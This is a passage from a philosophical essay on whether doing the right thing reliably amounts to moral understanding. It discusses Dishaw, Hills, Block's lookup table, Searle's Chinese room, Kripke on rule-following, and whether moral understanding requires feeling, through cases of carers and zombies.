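Hills and Sliwa both focus on understanding why an action is right or wrong. Dishaw (2024), in *The Object of Moral Understanding*, argues that this leaves out something important, which is understanding how a fact bears on what to do. His example is a hedge fund manager who plans to buy the rights to a medicine that many people desperately need and then raise the price. The manager agrees that this would be wrong and can explain that he could not justify it to the people who could no longer afford the medicine. Dishaw supposes that the manager also has the abilities on Hills's list. But the manager sees no reason to care about justifying himself to anyone, concludes that he should maximise his profits, and raises the price.

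This manager looks like the amoralist, who lacks concern but may have perfectly good moral understanding. Dishaw compares him with another manager, who concludes that he should not raise the price but can't resist the money. The second manager fails in motivation, but the first has also made a mistake in his thinking, because he doesn't see that an action's wrongness counts against doing it. If this is correct, some amoralists lack part of moral understanding, but those who reach the right conclusion about what to do and then ignore it may not lack any.

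One could reply that the first manager doesn't know what "wrong" means, so he can't understand why anything is wrong. Dishaw thinks this sets too high a standard for understanding. Someone can understand that Zoe became an ophthalmologist because it pays well and lets her help people, even if he doesn't know that ophthalmologists are doctors. In the same way, the manager can be right about what makes his plan wrong and still miss what follows from its being wrong.

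People can also have the practical kind of understanding without the explanatory kind. Anna, a journalist, is leaving for a dangerous region. If she tells her parents where she is going, they won't sleep, but she can hide it only by lying. After thinking carefully, she decides that lying is right. Dishaw supposes that she is mistaken. Anna can't understand why lying was right, since it wasn't, or why telling the truth was right, since she doesn't believe it was. Yet she saw that having to lie was a reason against hiding the trip, and that her parents' distress was a reason against telling them, so it would be harsh to say she understood nothing.

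Her colleague Xavier faces the same choice but gives his parents' distress no weight. Suppose he tells them the truth because it never occurs to him not to. If that was the right thing for him to do as well, he did right and Anna did wrong, although she understood her situation better than he understood his. A single decision, right or wrong, is therefore weak evidence of how well someone understands. If Xavier kept ignoring other people's distress, he would eventually do something cruel, and a defender of the hypothesis can point out that this is why it requires people to do the right thing reliably.

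Dishaw's account also makes understanding less intellectual. Suppose you wake up and remember that you promised to help a friend move house. You stop thinking about staying in bed and start wondering what to wear for carrying furniture. You understand how the promise bears on what to do, even if you have no idea why promises bind anyone, a question philosophers still disagree about. Dishaw does not offer a complete definition, but he thinks you must at least be aware of the fact, regard it as important, and be disposed to use it correctly when you deliberate.

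This helps with the carer who gives a patient's refusal exactly the weight that her manual prescribes. She might not grasp why refusals count, but on Dishaw's account she could still understand how a refusal bears on what to do. That depends on whether she regards the refusal itself as important. If she would start washing people against their will once somebody deleted the manual's entry on refusals, then she cares only about the entry.

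### Does this vindicate the hypothesis or change its subject?

If Hills is right, moral understanding is a set of abilities, and people can show their abilities. Someone who can do everything an understanding person can do would then have moral understanding, with no further private flash of insight required. This would support the view that performance is enough.

But only two of the six abilities are about reaching a verdict, and right conduct could show only those two. A carer who keeps her promise to one patient, and rightly breaks one to another because of an emergency, gives some evidence of the third and fourth abilities, but she may never say anything that shows the others. Explaining is also an action, but not usually a morally relevant one, since a colleague who gives a muddled account of why the concert was wrong has not normally done anything wrong. If we count her explanation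 as part of the performance, we have moved to the version of the hypothesis that also requires an agent to give the right reasons.

Hills's account supports that version well and makes it more demanding. The agent must give the right reasons for what she has done, find the reason behind somebody else's verdict, and explain cases she has never met. A defender of the equivalence hypothesis can require transfer to new cases, though not explanation, without changing the hypothesis, because "reliably" doing the right thing already included doing it in unfamiliar situations.

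On Sliwa's account, moral understanding does not require giving explanations, and Julie seems to be an ideal example for the original hypothesis. But Sliwa describes more than Julie's conduct. Julie does the right thing because she responds to what matters, whereas Sara, who could have the same record, does it because of a telephone call. If moral understanding is the capacity to know right from wrong, right conduct is usually a product of that capacity and good evidence for it, but not the same thing. Dishaw ties understanding most closely to action, yet his weak-willed manager understands how the wrongness of his plan bears on what he should do and acts wrongly anyway.

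None of these accounts therefore gives the constitutive version much support, unless its defender counts explaining as part of conduct. They support the evidential version more, because someone who regularly gets new cases right without help probably has the capacity Sliwa describes and can probably say something about her reasons, even if no more than Julie says.

Requiring explanations as well as verdicts doesn't solve the problem of borrowed performance, because Sara's adviser could dictate both. While the line was open, she could follow any explanation, give one that sounded like her own, and deal with every similar case her colleagues invented. They would see all six of Hills's abilities being used, but it would be the adviser who had them.

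## Could an agent match every right action and understand nothing?

Sara's adviser has to stay on the line because he thinks up each answer after he hears the question. Suppose he had instead worked out every answer in advance, written them down and died. Sara could then act rightly for the rest of her career by looking up each answer, and nobody would be thinking about her patients while she did it. If such a list is possible, an agent could match a good person's conduct in every situation and understand nothing.

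### The lookup table

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that can hold a sensible hour-long conversation about anything. Its programmers list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. When someone types a remark, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After the person's next remark, it finds the conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. Block says this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever remark it prints.

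A moral version would store situations instead of conversations. Each entry would record everything the agent had encountered so far and the right thing to do next. A robot carer could find the entry that matched its camera and microphone recordings and carry out the stored action. It would knock before entering a room and tell the truth to a man who wants to know how ill he is. Block argues that nothing in principle restricts his machine to typing. If its eyes transmit pictures made of dots, they can receive only a finite number of picture sequences in a finite time, so programmers could list them all.

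Block's machine supplies a case that older arguments against behaviourism lacked. Someone who isn't in pain can pretend to be, but it is hard to see how anything unintelligent could pretend perfectly to be intelligent, since the pretence would itself take intelligence. A confidence trickster similarly needs skill to pass for honest. The machine doesn't need such skill because other people have already used theirs to work out its responses.

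Block compares the machine with a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man looks like a genius until you learn his method. Block adds in a note that the machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it and it had no programmers to borrow from. His objection is that its processing is so elementary. He doesn't require an intelligent being to work as we do, and says it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent merely because their psychology differed from ours.

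### How big the table would have to be

Suppose twenty yes-or-no features settle what a carer ought to do, such as whether the patient has refused, whether he is confused and whether anyone has promised him something. If the features can occur in any combination, the table of right actions needs 2^20 entries, or about a million, which a cheap computer could store. With 300 features, it needs 2^300 entries, or about 2 × 10^90. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so each atom would have to store about twenty billion entries.

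The number of features grows quickly when the right action depends on the past. Whether a carer should sit with a patient on Thursday can depend on what she promised him on Monday and whether he released her from the promise on Tuesday. If each occasion has twenty features and the right action can depend on any combination of them over fifteen occasions, the table has to handle 300 features.

The numbers are even larger for conversation. Block's rough estimate for an hour of it is 10^1500 strings. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, estimates that a judge limited to 500 characters, mostly in common words, could type about 10^367 different things in a single turn. The volume of the observable universe is only about 2 × 10^185 cubic Planck lengths, and a cubic Planck length is far smaller than an atom.

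One coherent counterexample is enough to refute the constitutive version, so none of this saves it. Block says that his machine therefore need only be logically possible. A defender might answer that the machine isn't reliable because its table eventually runs out. Block replies that people eventually die, and that a table could in principle cover a whole human lifetime. The defender might then say that people could go on indefinitely if they had unlimited memory and never got bored. That may be true, but it is a claim about their mental mechanisms, not just their conduct.

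Another response is to require that the agent do right without searching through an exploding number of possibilities. This excludes the table, but Block points out that it does so by restricting how the agent produces its behaviour. Anyone who adds this requirement has therefore accepted that right conduct is not enough. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the nature of the machine's linguistic behaviour, not of its inner processes, counts against its intelligence. This argument is harder to make about the moral table, which by definition contains the right response to every situation.

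A bolder defender could say that the table does understand. McDermott argues that programmers might one day have a computational model of a human mind and could derive the table from it automatically, much as they speed up a program by storing its results. If we credited the model with mental states, he thinks, we should credit the optimised version with them too. This is a good reason to leave open whether something so simple to operate could have a mind. But suppose a carer has thought through ten thousand cases, then forgotten all her reasoning and, like the table, kept only the verdicts. She seems to have lost some of her understanding, even if she never gives a wrong answer about any of those cases.

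The evidential version does much better, because no real agent could succeed widely by lookup. McDermott reports that Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot make a similar point about the Turing Test, which they read as only having to work in the actual world. A robot with a million stored entries would lack answers for almost all of the 2 × 10^90 situations. If it met twenty unlisted situations and guessed between two actions each time, it would get them all right about once in a million attempts. A robot that regularly chose the right action in such situations would have to be doing something besides looking up answers.

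That something could still be fairly crude, because many entries share an answer and a rule can replace them. The rule "Never wash a patient who refuses" replaces half the entries about washing. A few such rules might be enough on a quiet ward, where most mornings are alike, and so might a rule of doing whatever brings the fewest complaints. Doing right in unusual situations is therefore better evidence of understanding than doing right in many similar ones.

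Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, deny that today's models are literally machines of Block's kind. The models memorise some passages, but their capacity for memorising is limited and they produce text that was not in their training data. A subtler worry is that they cope only with new cases that closely resemble the examples they learned from. Sceptics point to tasks on which superficial rewording made a model's performance collapse. Such a model would do more than look things up, but its good answers to familiar dilemmas would be weak evidence of what it would do in an unfamiliar one.

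### The Chinese room on the ward

Replacing the table with rules raises another objection, because John Searle argues that following rules for handling symbols is never enough for understanding. He made the argument in a 1980 paper, which MIT excerpts for students as *John R. Searle, "Minds, brains, and programs"* (2015). He imagines himself locked in a room with a large amount of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and rules in English that tell him which symbols to send out when others come in. He recognises the symbols only by their shapes. The incoming symbols are questions from people outside, and his answers become as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand any Chinese. A computer running the same program would have nothing that he lacks, so Searle concludes that it wouldn't understand Chinese either.

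Suppose the questions come from nurses in Beijing and the person in the room is a woman who knows no Chinese. The nurses ask whether to tell a dying man how ill he is when his son has begged them not to. She matches the shapes and sends out a wise and tactful answer. She does not know that the question was about a man, or dying, or telling the truth.

This example tests moral understanding less directly than it seems to, because the woman doesn't understand anything else either. The carer with the enormous manual is a better test, since she can read the manual and may still not see why a refusal matters. But if Searle is right that no program is enough for grasping what words mean, then no program is enough for understanding morality either, however well it advises the nurses.

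The best-known answer is the systems reply, according to which the woman doesn't understand Chinese but is only one part of a system that does, along with the rules, the stored symbols and her notes. Searle replies that she could memorise all of it and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside her, he argues, and she still wouldn't understand Chinese. In a letter quoted in The New York Review of Books, he also insists that "bits of paper" add nothing to the powers of a person's brain.

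Memorising the rules may not settle the matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, David Cole and Block both think the result would be more like two people in one head. Suppose the woman believes that nobody should ever tell a patient bad news, but the Chinese answers consistently recommend honesty and defend it when the nurses object. The answers don't express her opinions, so her failure to understand them doesn't show that nobody does. Searle would say that this begs the question, because the only reason to believe in a second person is that the answers are good. He is right that the systems reply doesn't prove that anyone understands, but he still can't infer from the woman's ignorance that nobody does.

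The gap is even clearer when the room controls a body. The encyclopedia entry describes a case in which the operator follows the rules while a giant robot under the program's control smashes much of Tokyo. The operator isn't guilty of homicide, because he is not the agent who did it. Nor would he deserve the credit if the robot cared well for patients. The equivalence hypothesis is about the agent that acts, which here is the robot, and we can't infer from the operator's confusion whether the robot understands.

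Other critics argue that Searle's reasoning about the room applies equally to the brain. Paul and Patricia Churchland point out that no neuron in a brain understands English, although the whole brain does. Ray Kurzweil argues that the same reasoning would show that humans understand nothing either, since brains work by manipulating chemical concentrations that mean nothing in themselves. Searle accepts that brains are machines that think, but says they think because of their causal powers, not because they run a program. This avoids Kurzweil's conclusion, but Searle must then explain which causal powers matter and why a computer couldn't have them.

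The philosopher Don Howard applies the parity argument to ethics in Big Questions Online's *Can Machines Become Moral?*. Critics complain that when a machine has learned its morals, nobody can see how it reaches a decision. Howard answers that human moral competence is just as opaque, since people mostly act from habit and come up with reasons afterwards. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands a complete record of a machine's reasoning, but it doesn't show that the machine understands, because two opaque agents can work very differently inside.

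Searle's room is therefore a weaker counterexample to the constitutive version than Block's table. Block was an early supporter of the systems reply, and he thinks some systems that manipulate symbols are intelligent. He objects to the table because it does so little with what it stores, and that objection applies whether or not there is a person inside.

### Two rules that fit the same record

Even if the nurses in Beijing were sure that the room followed some moral rule, they could not work out which one from its answers so far. Ludwig Wittgenstein illustrates this difficulty with a pupil who adds 2 correctly up to 1000 and then writes 1004. Saul Kripke turned it into a general argument in 1982. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains, he supposes that you have never added numbers as large as 57. You work out that 68 + 57 is 125.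 A sceptic says that by "plus" you always meant "quus", which gives the same results as addition for numbers below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If so, you should have answered 5. All your earlier calculations fit both rules.

Here is a moral case. A carer has never washed a patient who refused, and has washed everyone else when they needed it. Her conduct fits both of these rules:

- Do not wash a patient who refuses.
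- Do not wash a patient who refuses, unless his daughter insists.

No daughter has ever insisted, so the rules have agreed every time. Tomorrow a man refuses, his daughter insists, and they disagree.

There are far more than two such rules. Suppose three features might matter to whether a carer should wash a patient who needs it: whether he refuses, whether he is confused and whether his daughter insists. These combine into eight kinds of case. If the carer has met all four kinds in which the daughter doesn't insist, four remain, and a rule could require either washing or not washing in each, so sixteen rules fit her record. If there were twenty features and she had met a thousand kinds of case, 2^1,047,576 rules would fit, a number with more than 315,000 digits.

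Asking her for reasons helps only partly. If she says "I respect what patients want", we can ask whether that includes patients with insistent daughters. She may say yes, but her words are also part of a finite record, and a sceptic can give them an odd meaning, just as he did with "plus". The version of the hypothesis that requires an agent to give the right reasons therefore has the same problem.

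Kripke's sceptic argues that even if you knew everything about your past behaviour and your own mind, you couldn't find a fact that made it true that you meant plus, so more evidence wouldn't help. This would be a problem for opponents of the equivalence hypothesis too. They might say that a good carer has the right rule in her mind and a mimic doesn't, but the sceptic would ask what makes it that rule and not a deviant one, since a rule in her head needs interpreting as much as one in a manual.

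### How much can defenders recover?

Most of the deviant rules are needlessly complicated, which is a good reason to reject them as explanations of the carer's conduct. Nobody would suspect her of making an exception for insistent daughters without some reason to. But simplicity doesn't rule out every bad rule, because "do whatever brings the fewest complaints" is short and may fit her record perfectly. The correct rule may even be more complicated than a wrong one, as it was for the child who told the truth to a killer. Kripke also rejects simplicity as an answer to the sceptic. It can be a reason to prefer one account of what someone meant, but it doesn't seem to be what makes that account true.

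A person's dispositions do more than her actions to determine which rule she is following. If the carer would refuse to wash the man even when his daughter insisted, she isn't following the rule with the exception, whether or not anyone ever finds out. Kripke has several objections to explaining meaning through dispositions, and they affect the hypothesis differently.

One of them is that our dispositions are finite. Some numbers are too big for anyone to add, so what you would say about numbers you can handle doesn't settle whether you mean plus or a rule that differs from plus only for enormous numbers. Simon Blackburn answers that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, although it could never get there, and that a person's dispositions might likewise extend beyond her reach. Paul Boghossian replies that the glass would still be the same sort of glass on Alpha Centauri, whereas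 a person might need a brain the size of the universe to add the largest numbers. A defender of the equivalence hypothesis can mostly avoid this dispute, because a usable version already limits the range of situations. A carer can understand morality without being able to cope with a dilemma that has ten billion relevant details.

Kripke also objects that people can be disposed to make mistakes. Suppose the carer is rough with patients whenever she is exhausted. If her dispositions determine her rule, her rule is to be gentle except when exhausted, and she never breaks it. The hypothesis avoids this conclusion because its standard is what is right, not a rule inferred from her behaviour. Her roughness is therefore a lapse, whatever she is disposed to do.

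His remaining objection is harder to avoid. What someone would do is not the same as what she should do, and a disposition to act rightly doesn't by itself show that she acts that way because it is right. Block's table would have the right dispositions in every situation it covers. We can therefore infer from an agent's dispositions which rule her conduct fits, but not whether she grasps the reasons for it.

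Kripke replies, on Wittgenstein's behalf, that a community says someone means addition by "plus" when her answers agree with its own often enough, especially in simple cases. McDowell similarly thinks that our confidence in how people will go on rests on the responses they share. This explains why the carer's colleagues trust her without ruling out millions of strange rules. She and her colleagues learned to care for patients in much the same way, and they correct one another when someone goes wrong.

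In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) draws a stricter conclusion from Wittgenstein and the philosopher Robert Brandom. Fenoglio argues that an agent can be committed to something only if it belongs to a practice in which other people can challenge what it does, sanction it and make it bear the consequences. On this view, nothing about an isolated system could settle whether it had this standing, and no amount of good behaviour could prove it. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give machines that standing. If moral understanding requires it, good conduct is not enough for anyone. But a place in a practice seems a strange requirement for understanding. A carer shipwrecked alone on an island would no longer have colleagues to challenge her, but she would presumably still understand why it is wrong to break promises to patients.

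We also can't always learn the right rule from shared practice. On the callous ward, the staff all agree on the wrong one. Even on a good ward, the staff have handled only a finite number of cases. If no daughter has ever insisted, their shared record fits both rules about washing, just as the carer's own record does. When a daughter first insists, the carer's colleagues may not know what to do. They will have to ask why a patient's refusal mattered in the earlier cases, and whether anything about the daughter changes that.

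## Does moral understanding require feeling?

One of the carer's colleagues may remember a stranger pulling at her nightdress while she lay in a hospital bed. She knows how it feels when someone carries on after you have said no, and she may think this is why the man's refusal matters, whatever his daughter wants. If understanding a refusal requires some such experience, an agent that felt nothing might always give refusals the right weight without understanding why they matter.

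Nora, a hypothetical carer, was born unable to feel physical pain, as a few people are. She has burned her hand on a stove without noticing, but she has felt fear, shame and grief like anyone else. A second hypothetical carer is a zombie, which winces when it burns its hand but feels nothing at all.

### Moral zombies

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, accepts that we can conceive of creatures like the second carer but denies that they could be moral agents. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

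1. To understand what it means to inflict pain on someone, an agent must know from experience what pain is like.
2. An agent that cannot feel cannot value anything.
3. An agent that does not value anything cannot act for moral reasons.
4. A moral agent must understand what it means to hurt people and be able to act for moral reasons.
5. A zombie cannot feel.
6. A zombie is therefore not a moral agent.

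Premise 1 is about knowledge, while premises 2 and 3 are about valuing, and a person could accept either claim without the other. If Véliz is right about valuing, someone who lost all feeling in an accident would no longer value anything, but he might still remember what toothache was like. Nora has never had toothache, but she values her patients' comfort. The claim about knowledge bears more directly on the equivalence hypothesis, because the amoralist seems able to understand why a remark was cruel without caring that it was.

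In one of Véliz's examples, a woman asks a zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves. Véliz doubts that it has responded to the woman's reason, since it has never felt pain. Similarly, she thinks a robot might offer to carry someone's heavy shopping, but that the person's aching arms would be an instruction for the robot and not a reason.

Premise 1 would also count against Nora if taken literally, but Véliz doesn't want it to be so strict. She says that someone who has never given birth can empathise with a woman in labour, and that a general sense of what pleasure and pain are like is enough. Nora has such a sense if grief and fear count as pain, and it would be odd to exclude them. When a patient asks her to loosen a bandage, she can compare his wish for the pain to stop with her own wish for the week after her mother's funeral to be over. She will have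 to ask more questions than her colleagues because she can't guess which dressings sting, but she doesn't seem to misunderstand why stinging matters.

The zombie has no experience of pain to compare with the patient's. It knows that people in pain cry out, sleep badly and want the pain to stop, but not what pain feels like. This may matter because how pain feels is a large part of why it is wrong to cause it. If moral understanding means grasping why actions are wrong, the zombie lacks part of the explanation. Similarly, someone who had never found anything funny could learn which jokes make people laugh without fully understanding why.

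Even so, the zombie could understand part of morality. Suppose a patient has been promised the bed by the window, but a nurse gives it to another patient whose son tips her. To see why this is unfair, the zombie needs to know about the promise and the tip, and it can know about both. Véliz could answer that unfairness matters only because the people involved have feelings. But the zombie can also know that they have feelings, so it would lack only the knowledge of what those feelings are like.

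### Can an agent without feelings have the other capacities?

Semler approaches the question by taking four capacities that a moral agent needs and asking whether each one requires phenomenal consciousness.

Acting intentionally takes beliefs, desires and intentions, and Semler argues that these often have no feeling attached. Kaitlyn packs her passport for Zurich because she believes that Switzerland is a country, but believing this doesn't feel like anything to her. Thea can want a marker to write on a whiteboard without feeling any longing for it. Some theories tie desire to pleasure, but Semler objects that if satisfying a desire causes pleasure, the pleasure can't be the desire itself. This objection is less effective against a theory on which desire is the pleasant anticipation of getting something, since the anticipation comes before the desire is satisfied. Still, it would be strange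 to insist that Thea must look forward to getting the marker in order to want it.

The second capacity is having moral concepts. People can have the concept of sandpaper without ever touching any. Semler thinks pain is similar, because the concept we use to think about other people's pain doesn't depend on feeling it ourselves. She considers an objection from the philosopher Rodogno, who imagines a blind woman with a device that identifies the light frequencies of whatever she touches. The woman can draw most of the conclusions about colour that sighted people do, but Rodogno thinks she can't grasp why some colours make people calm, and that someone without moral emotions would similarly fail to grasp "morally wrong". Semler replies that the woman surely has the concept of red, and that she can learn from others that blue is calming and even study why. This seems right, but having a concept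 doesn't require much, since a new carer has the concept of wrongness long before she can see why gossip about patients is wrong.

Third, a moral agent has to respond to moral reasons. Véliz thinks that it must "feel the pull" of a reason in order to change course because of it. Semler answers that people usually decide this way, but that deciding doesn't require it. If we learned that a woman had made a long series of flexible and sensible moral decisions uninfluenced by her feelings, we wouldn't conclude that she had ignored the reasons. Feelings can also lead people to act wrongly, as when a carer avoids a patient because he disgusts her. On Semler's account, the zombie responds to a reason as fully as anyone does when it moves its foot because it believes that it is hurting someone and wants not to.

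### Semler on understanding

The fourth capacity is moral understanding. Semler begins with Hills's six abilities, such as following an explanation and reaching the right verdict in a similar case, and finds that none of them requires consciousness. The zombie could explain as well as anyone on the ward why it was wrong to go to the concert.

Perhaps the list leaves out empathy. Semler distinguishes cognitive empathy, which is representing what someone else feels, from affective empathy, which is feeling it with them. The zombie has only cognitive empathy. She argues that this is enough, because an agent that accurately represents how everyone feels has all the morally relevant information it needs. She also draws on Sliwa, who gives experience an important role in moral understanding but allows that such understanding can be acquired in other ways. An agent without experience could use those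 other ways, although Semler admits its grasp of what makes an action wrong might be less rich.

She then turns to the idea that an agent needs at least a kernel of experience, from which it can work out what other experiences mean to people. She doubts that we understand other people in this way:

- Mel has been sad, but she can't understand depression just by thinking about her own sadness. A depressed friend might rightly resent the suggestion that she could.
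- Someone who has never been a refugee can still understand why it matters morally that a person is one.
- Nobody can imagine what it is like for an octopus to suffer, yet we understand why it would be wrong to make one suffer.

These examples show that we can understand a wrong without having had the victim's experience, but not that we could understand it without having had any experience at all. We think it is wrong to hurt an octopus because we suppose that being hurt feels bad to it, and we know from our own lives what it is for something to feel bad. Similarly, a person who has only ever seen grey can't picture crimson, but her eyesight may still help her understand what colours are.

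Semler concedes that the people in her examples are conscious, that nothing we know of has moral understanding without consciousness, and that her claim is therefore partly speculative. But she asks her opponents to explain why it isn't enough to know that pain is bad without having felt it, and why a little experience of something bad would help an agent understand morality in general.

A plausible answer to the first demand is that the feeling of pain is part of what makes pain bad. The second is harder to meet, because it isn't obvious why having had a toothache should help anyone understand betrayal. Nora's comparison between the bandage and her week of mourning suggests that what carries over is the desire for something to stop. But if desires need not involve feelings, the zombie can also want things to stop.

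Finally, Semler imagines a zombie that has harmed someone, can explain why this was wrong and offers to compensate the victim. She sees no clear reason to excuse it just because it doesn't know what being harmed feels like. But I may hold a man responsible for breaking a promise even if he has only a limited understanding of promises. The example therefore supports the view that the zombie understands enough to be responsible, but Nora may still understand more.

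### Can anything matter to a zombie?

The rest of Véliz's argument is about valuing. Following David Hume, she holds that beliefs alone don't move anyone to act morally. When we think of injuring someone, we remember what injury feels like and flinch. An unfeeling machine could at most have a list of "values", each with a numerical weight.

Semler replies that the view that only feelings can motivate us is close to the view that people do everything for their own pleasure, which most philosophers reject. This is a little unfair to Véliz. A carer who sits with a lonely patient out of pity may be moved by a feeling, but she is trying to help him, not to get rid of her pity.

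Semler's better reply is that an agent without feelings could still want other people to be well off, and might have fewer selfish desires than we do because it would get no enjoyment from satisfying them. Suppose the zombie gives up its day off to stay with a dying man and argues with the manager for months about staffing. It seems wrong to describe this as consulting a list. Yet it is hard to believe that the man's death matters to the zombie if nothing has ever felt good or bad to it. Whether it does may affect how much credit the zombie deserves more than how much it understands.

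Howard (2018), in *Sentimentalism about Moral Understanding*, connects moral understanding and feeling more closely. He argues that someone can know that a fact gives her a moral reason without being in a position to act for that reason. He supports this with cases about belief. For example, a detective might know that the fingerprints point to the butler but base her belief in his guilt only on her dislike of his manners. Similarly, someone who has learned from an adviser that a patient's distress is a reason to stay may be unable to stay for that reason. Howard argues that she lacks a state that is at least partly non-cognitive, meaning that it involves more than having the right beliefs, and he thinks this state deserves to be called a kind of moral understanding.

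If Howard is right, the amoralist doesn't fully understand what he explains so well. But a non-cognitive state need not be felt. Desire is the standard example, and if Semler is right about desire, the zombie may have the non-cognitive state Howard requires.

### Emotion as a way of grasping what is wrong

Other sentimentalists do require feeling. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism*, epistemic sentimentalists hold that suitable emotional responses are central to moral justification or understanding. *The Role of Affect in Moral Grasp and Understanding* (2025) develops such a view by comparing moral understanding with understanding a size. You may have read that the sun has 1.3 million times the volume of the earth, but only grasp the difference when someone holds up an apple seed next to a football. The paper argues that guilt and indignation help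 us grasp morality in a similar way. You may know that your lie was wrong, but you experience it as wrong when you feel guilty.

On this view, a person fully grasps that a particular act was wrong only if she feels an emotion that fits the act and has the right strength. To grasp a general principle, she must be disposed to feel the right things about the cases she meets, including the exceptions. Someone who understands that lying is wrong will be angry to learn that her husband has been hiding an affair, but delighted to learn that he lied about going to the shops because he was taking her to the opera.

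The paper also argues, against Hills, that the six abilities are signs of understanding, not what it consists in. Mary, the vegetarian, still has all six when she is asleep, so having them can't be what it is to understand something actively. She can also lie awake thinking that it is wrong to eat meat, without explaining anything or drawing a conclusion about a new case, and her understanding is then active although she isn't using the abilities. Hills could reply that Mary is already explaining the verdict to herself if she has the cruelty of farming in mind as the reason. If she is only repeating the verdict, she is doing nothing that Eleanor, who took Mary's word for it, couldn't do.

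The sentimentalist view is more persuasive about enormous wrongs. Most people know that the Holocaust was atrocious but would hesitate to say that they fully comprehend how atrocious it was. According to the paper, they hesitate because nobody can feel as much as the Holocaust warrants. By Hills's standard, its wrongness is fairly easy to understand, because anyone who knows the facts can explain what made it atrocious.

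Requiring feeling of a certain strength causes problems in ordinary cases, though. A carer who has sat with two hundred dying patients may feel less at the next death than a trainee on her first night, but it would be odd to conclude that the trainee better understands what they both owe the patient. The paper calls emotion only one central component of moral understanding, so the experienced carer could make up for weaker feeling in other ways. But this makes it less clear that someone who felt nothing would lack moral understanding altogether.

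Nora meets this account's emotional requirement for moral understanding, since she can feel as indignant and guilty as anyone. The zombie can say that it is furious and slam a door, but it has no emotions, so on this account it never grasps that anything is wrong.

### Shame and remorse

In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, Kenneth Himma says a moral agent must know right from wrong, which includes understanding moral rules, noticing which facts make a rule relevant, and applying the rule. He acknowledges that none of these requirements mentions consciousness, but he thinks they all presuppose it. His main reason is that it is irrational to praise or blame something that can't feel pride or shame.

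That is a reason to doubt whether we can hold the zombie accountable, not whether it knows right from wrong. Scolding it might be pointless even if it knew what it had done. Nora has the knowledge that Himma requires and can also feel shame. The zombie seems to have that knowledge too, but it lacks the capacity for shame that would make blame worthwhile.

Robert Sparrow's argument from remorse bears more directly on understanding. In *The Turing Triage Test* (2004), Sparrow describes a hospital doctor who has enough electricity to keep only one of two patients alive. Whichever patient she saves, remorse would be appropriate. She may not feel any, perhaps because a worse disaster follows, but if she couldn't imagine feeling it, she would not have appreciated what kind of decision she was making. Sparrow follows the philosopher Raimond Gaita in thinking that remorse is directed at the person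 we have wronged, not at the rule we have broken. When we feel remorse, we might typically see that person's face in our dreams.

Two doctors could therefore save the same patient and give the same medical reasons, while only one of them understood that she had let a particular man die. Over time, their behavior would probably differ, for instance in how they spoke to the man's widow. The zombie is a harder case because it would speak to her just as the doctor who understood would.

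Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, extends the argument to artificial agents. He imagines Adam, who has to decide whether doctors should go on treating his father. Adam asks an app that reproduces the advice of ethics experts, does as it suggests and sleeps easily. Sparrow contrasts him with Brian, who uses an app to calculate the interest on a mortgage and doesn't seem shallow for doing so. Sparrow argues that anyone could do Brian's calculation for him, whereas Adam's decision is his own, as will be any remorse about it. He concludes that a machine can't face a decision that is its own in this way, because it makes no sense to suppose that guilt might blight its life.

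In the earlier paper, he explains why by imagining a machine that looks like a filing cabinet with lights on the front. An engineer tells us which pattern of lights means it is suffering, and we try to treat it kindly. Then she comes back and says she was reading the wrong manual. Sparrow thinks that after this, nothing the machine does could assure us that it feels anything. We have no such general doubt about other people, because we see pain in their faces without inferring it. He thinks giving the machine a face wouldn't help, since we would still wonder about its design.

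The story shows that we could be badly wrong about what the lights mean, but it doesn't show that the machine feels nothing. It also doesn't rule out the zombie, which has a human face and a human life, and whose colleagues would see remorse in it as readily as they see it in Nora. Sparrow presumably wouldn't be troubled by this, because he thinks that anyone who seriously doubts whether the people around him have inner lives has gone wrong. But then he is objecting to machines, not to the idea that conduct, together with a face and a shared life, is enough for moral understanding.

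### What depends on the answer

If moral understanding requires feeling, and if an agent without feeling (a "zombie") could behave exactly as we do, then the constitutive version of the hypothesis is false. Requiring the right reasons as well as the right actions would not save it, because the zombie would give those reasons too. No test of behaviour could be conclusive either, because a zombie asked whether it knew what toothache was like would answer just as we do.

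A defender of the hypothesis can side with Semler and deny that feeling is necessary. Or she can deny that zombies are possible, perhaps because she is a functionalist and thinks that anything that worked exactly as we do inside would also feel as we do. But Block's lookup table could match our behaviour while working nothing like us inside, and few people would think it had feelings. So if feeling is necessary, the table refutes the constitutive version even if zombies are impossible.

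Véliz's work unexpectedly supports the evidential version. She argues that an unfeeling machine can only follow substitutes for moral reasons, such as a rule against making people cry. The rule fails when a child needs a vaccination, so a programmer adds an exception, and then it fails somewhere else. This can't be true of the zombie, which by definition makes only the mistakes we would make. But if it is true of the unfeeling agents we might actually meet, then an agent that keeps doing the right thing in unfamiliar situations probably has feelings. This evidence is stronger the more feeling contributes to good conduct.

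Véliz doubted in 2021 that algorithms would ever replicate human moral judgement. Since then, readers have preferred language models' moral advice to Appiah's. Either those models have feelings, or giving good advice takes less feeling than Véliz's argument suggests. In her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), supervised by Véliz and Hills, Semler denies that existing AI systems have moral understanding, but she doesn't attribute this to their lack of consciousness. She also argues that unfeeling agents could not fill certain roles in the moral community even if they were moral agents. For example, a dying man might reasonably want company from someone who can feel sorry that he is dying.

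He would have trouble finding out by asking. When Nora says she is sorry, the simplest explanation is that she is. A language model has learned how sorry people talk from an enormous amount of human writing, so it could say the same thing equally well whether or not it felt anything.

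## What do psychopathy, infants and animals show about conduct and understanding?

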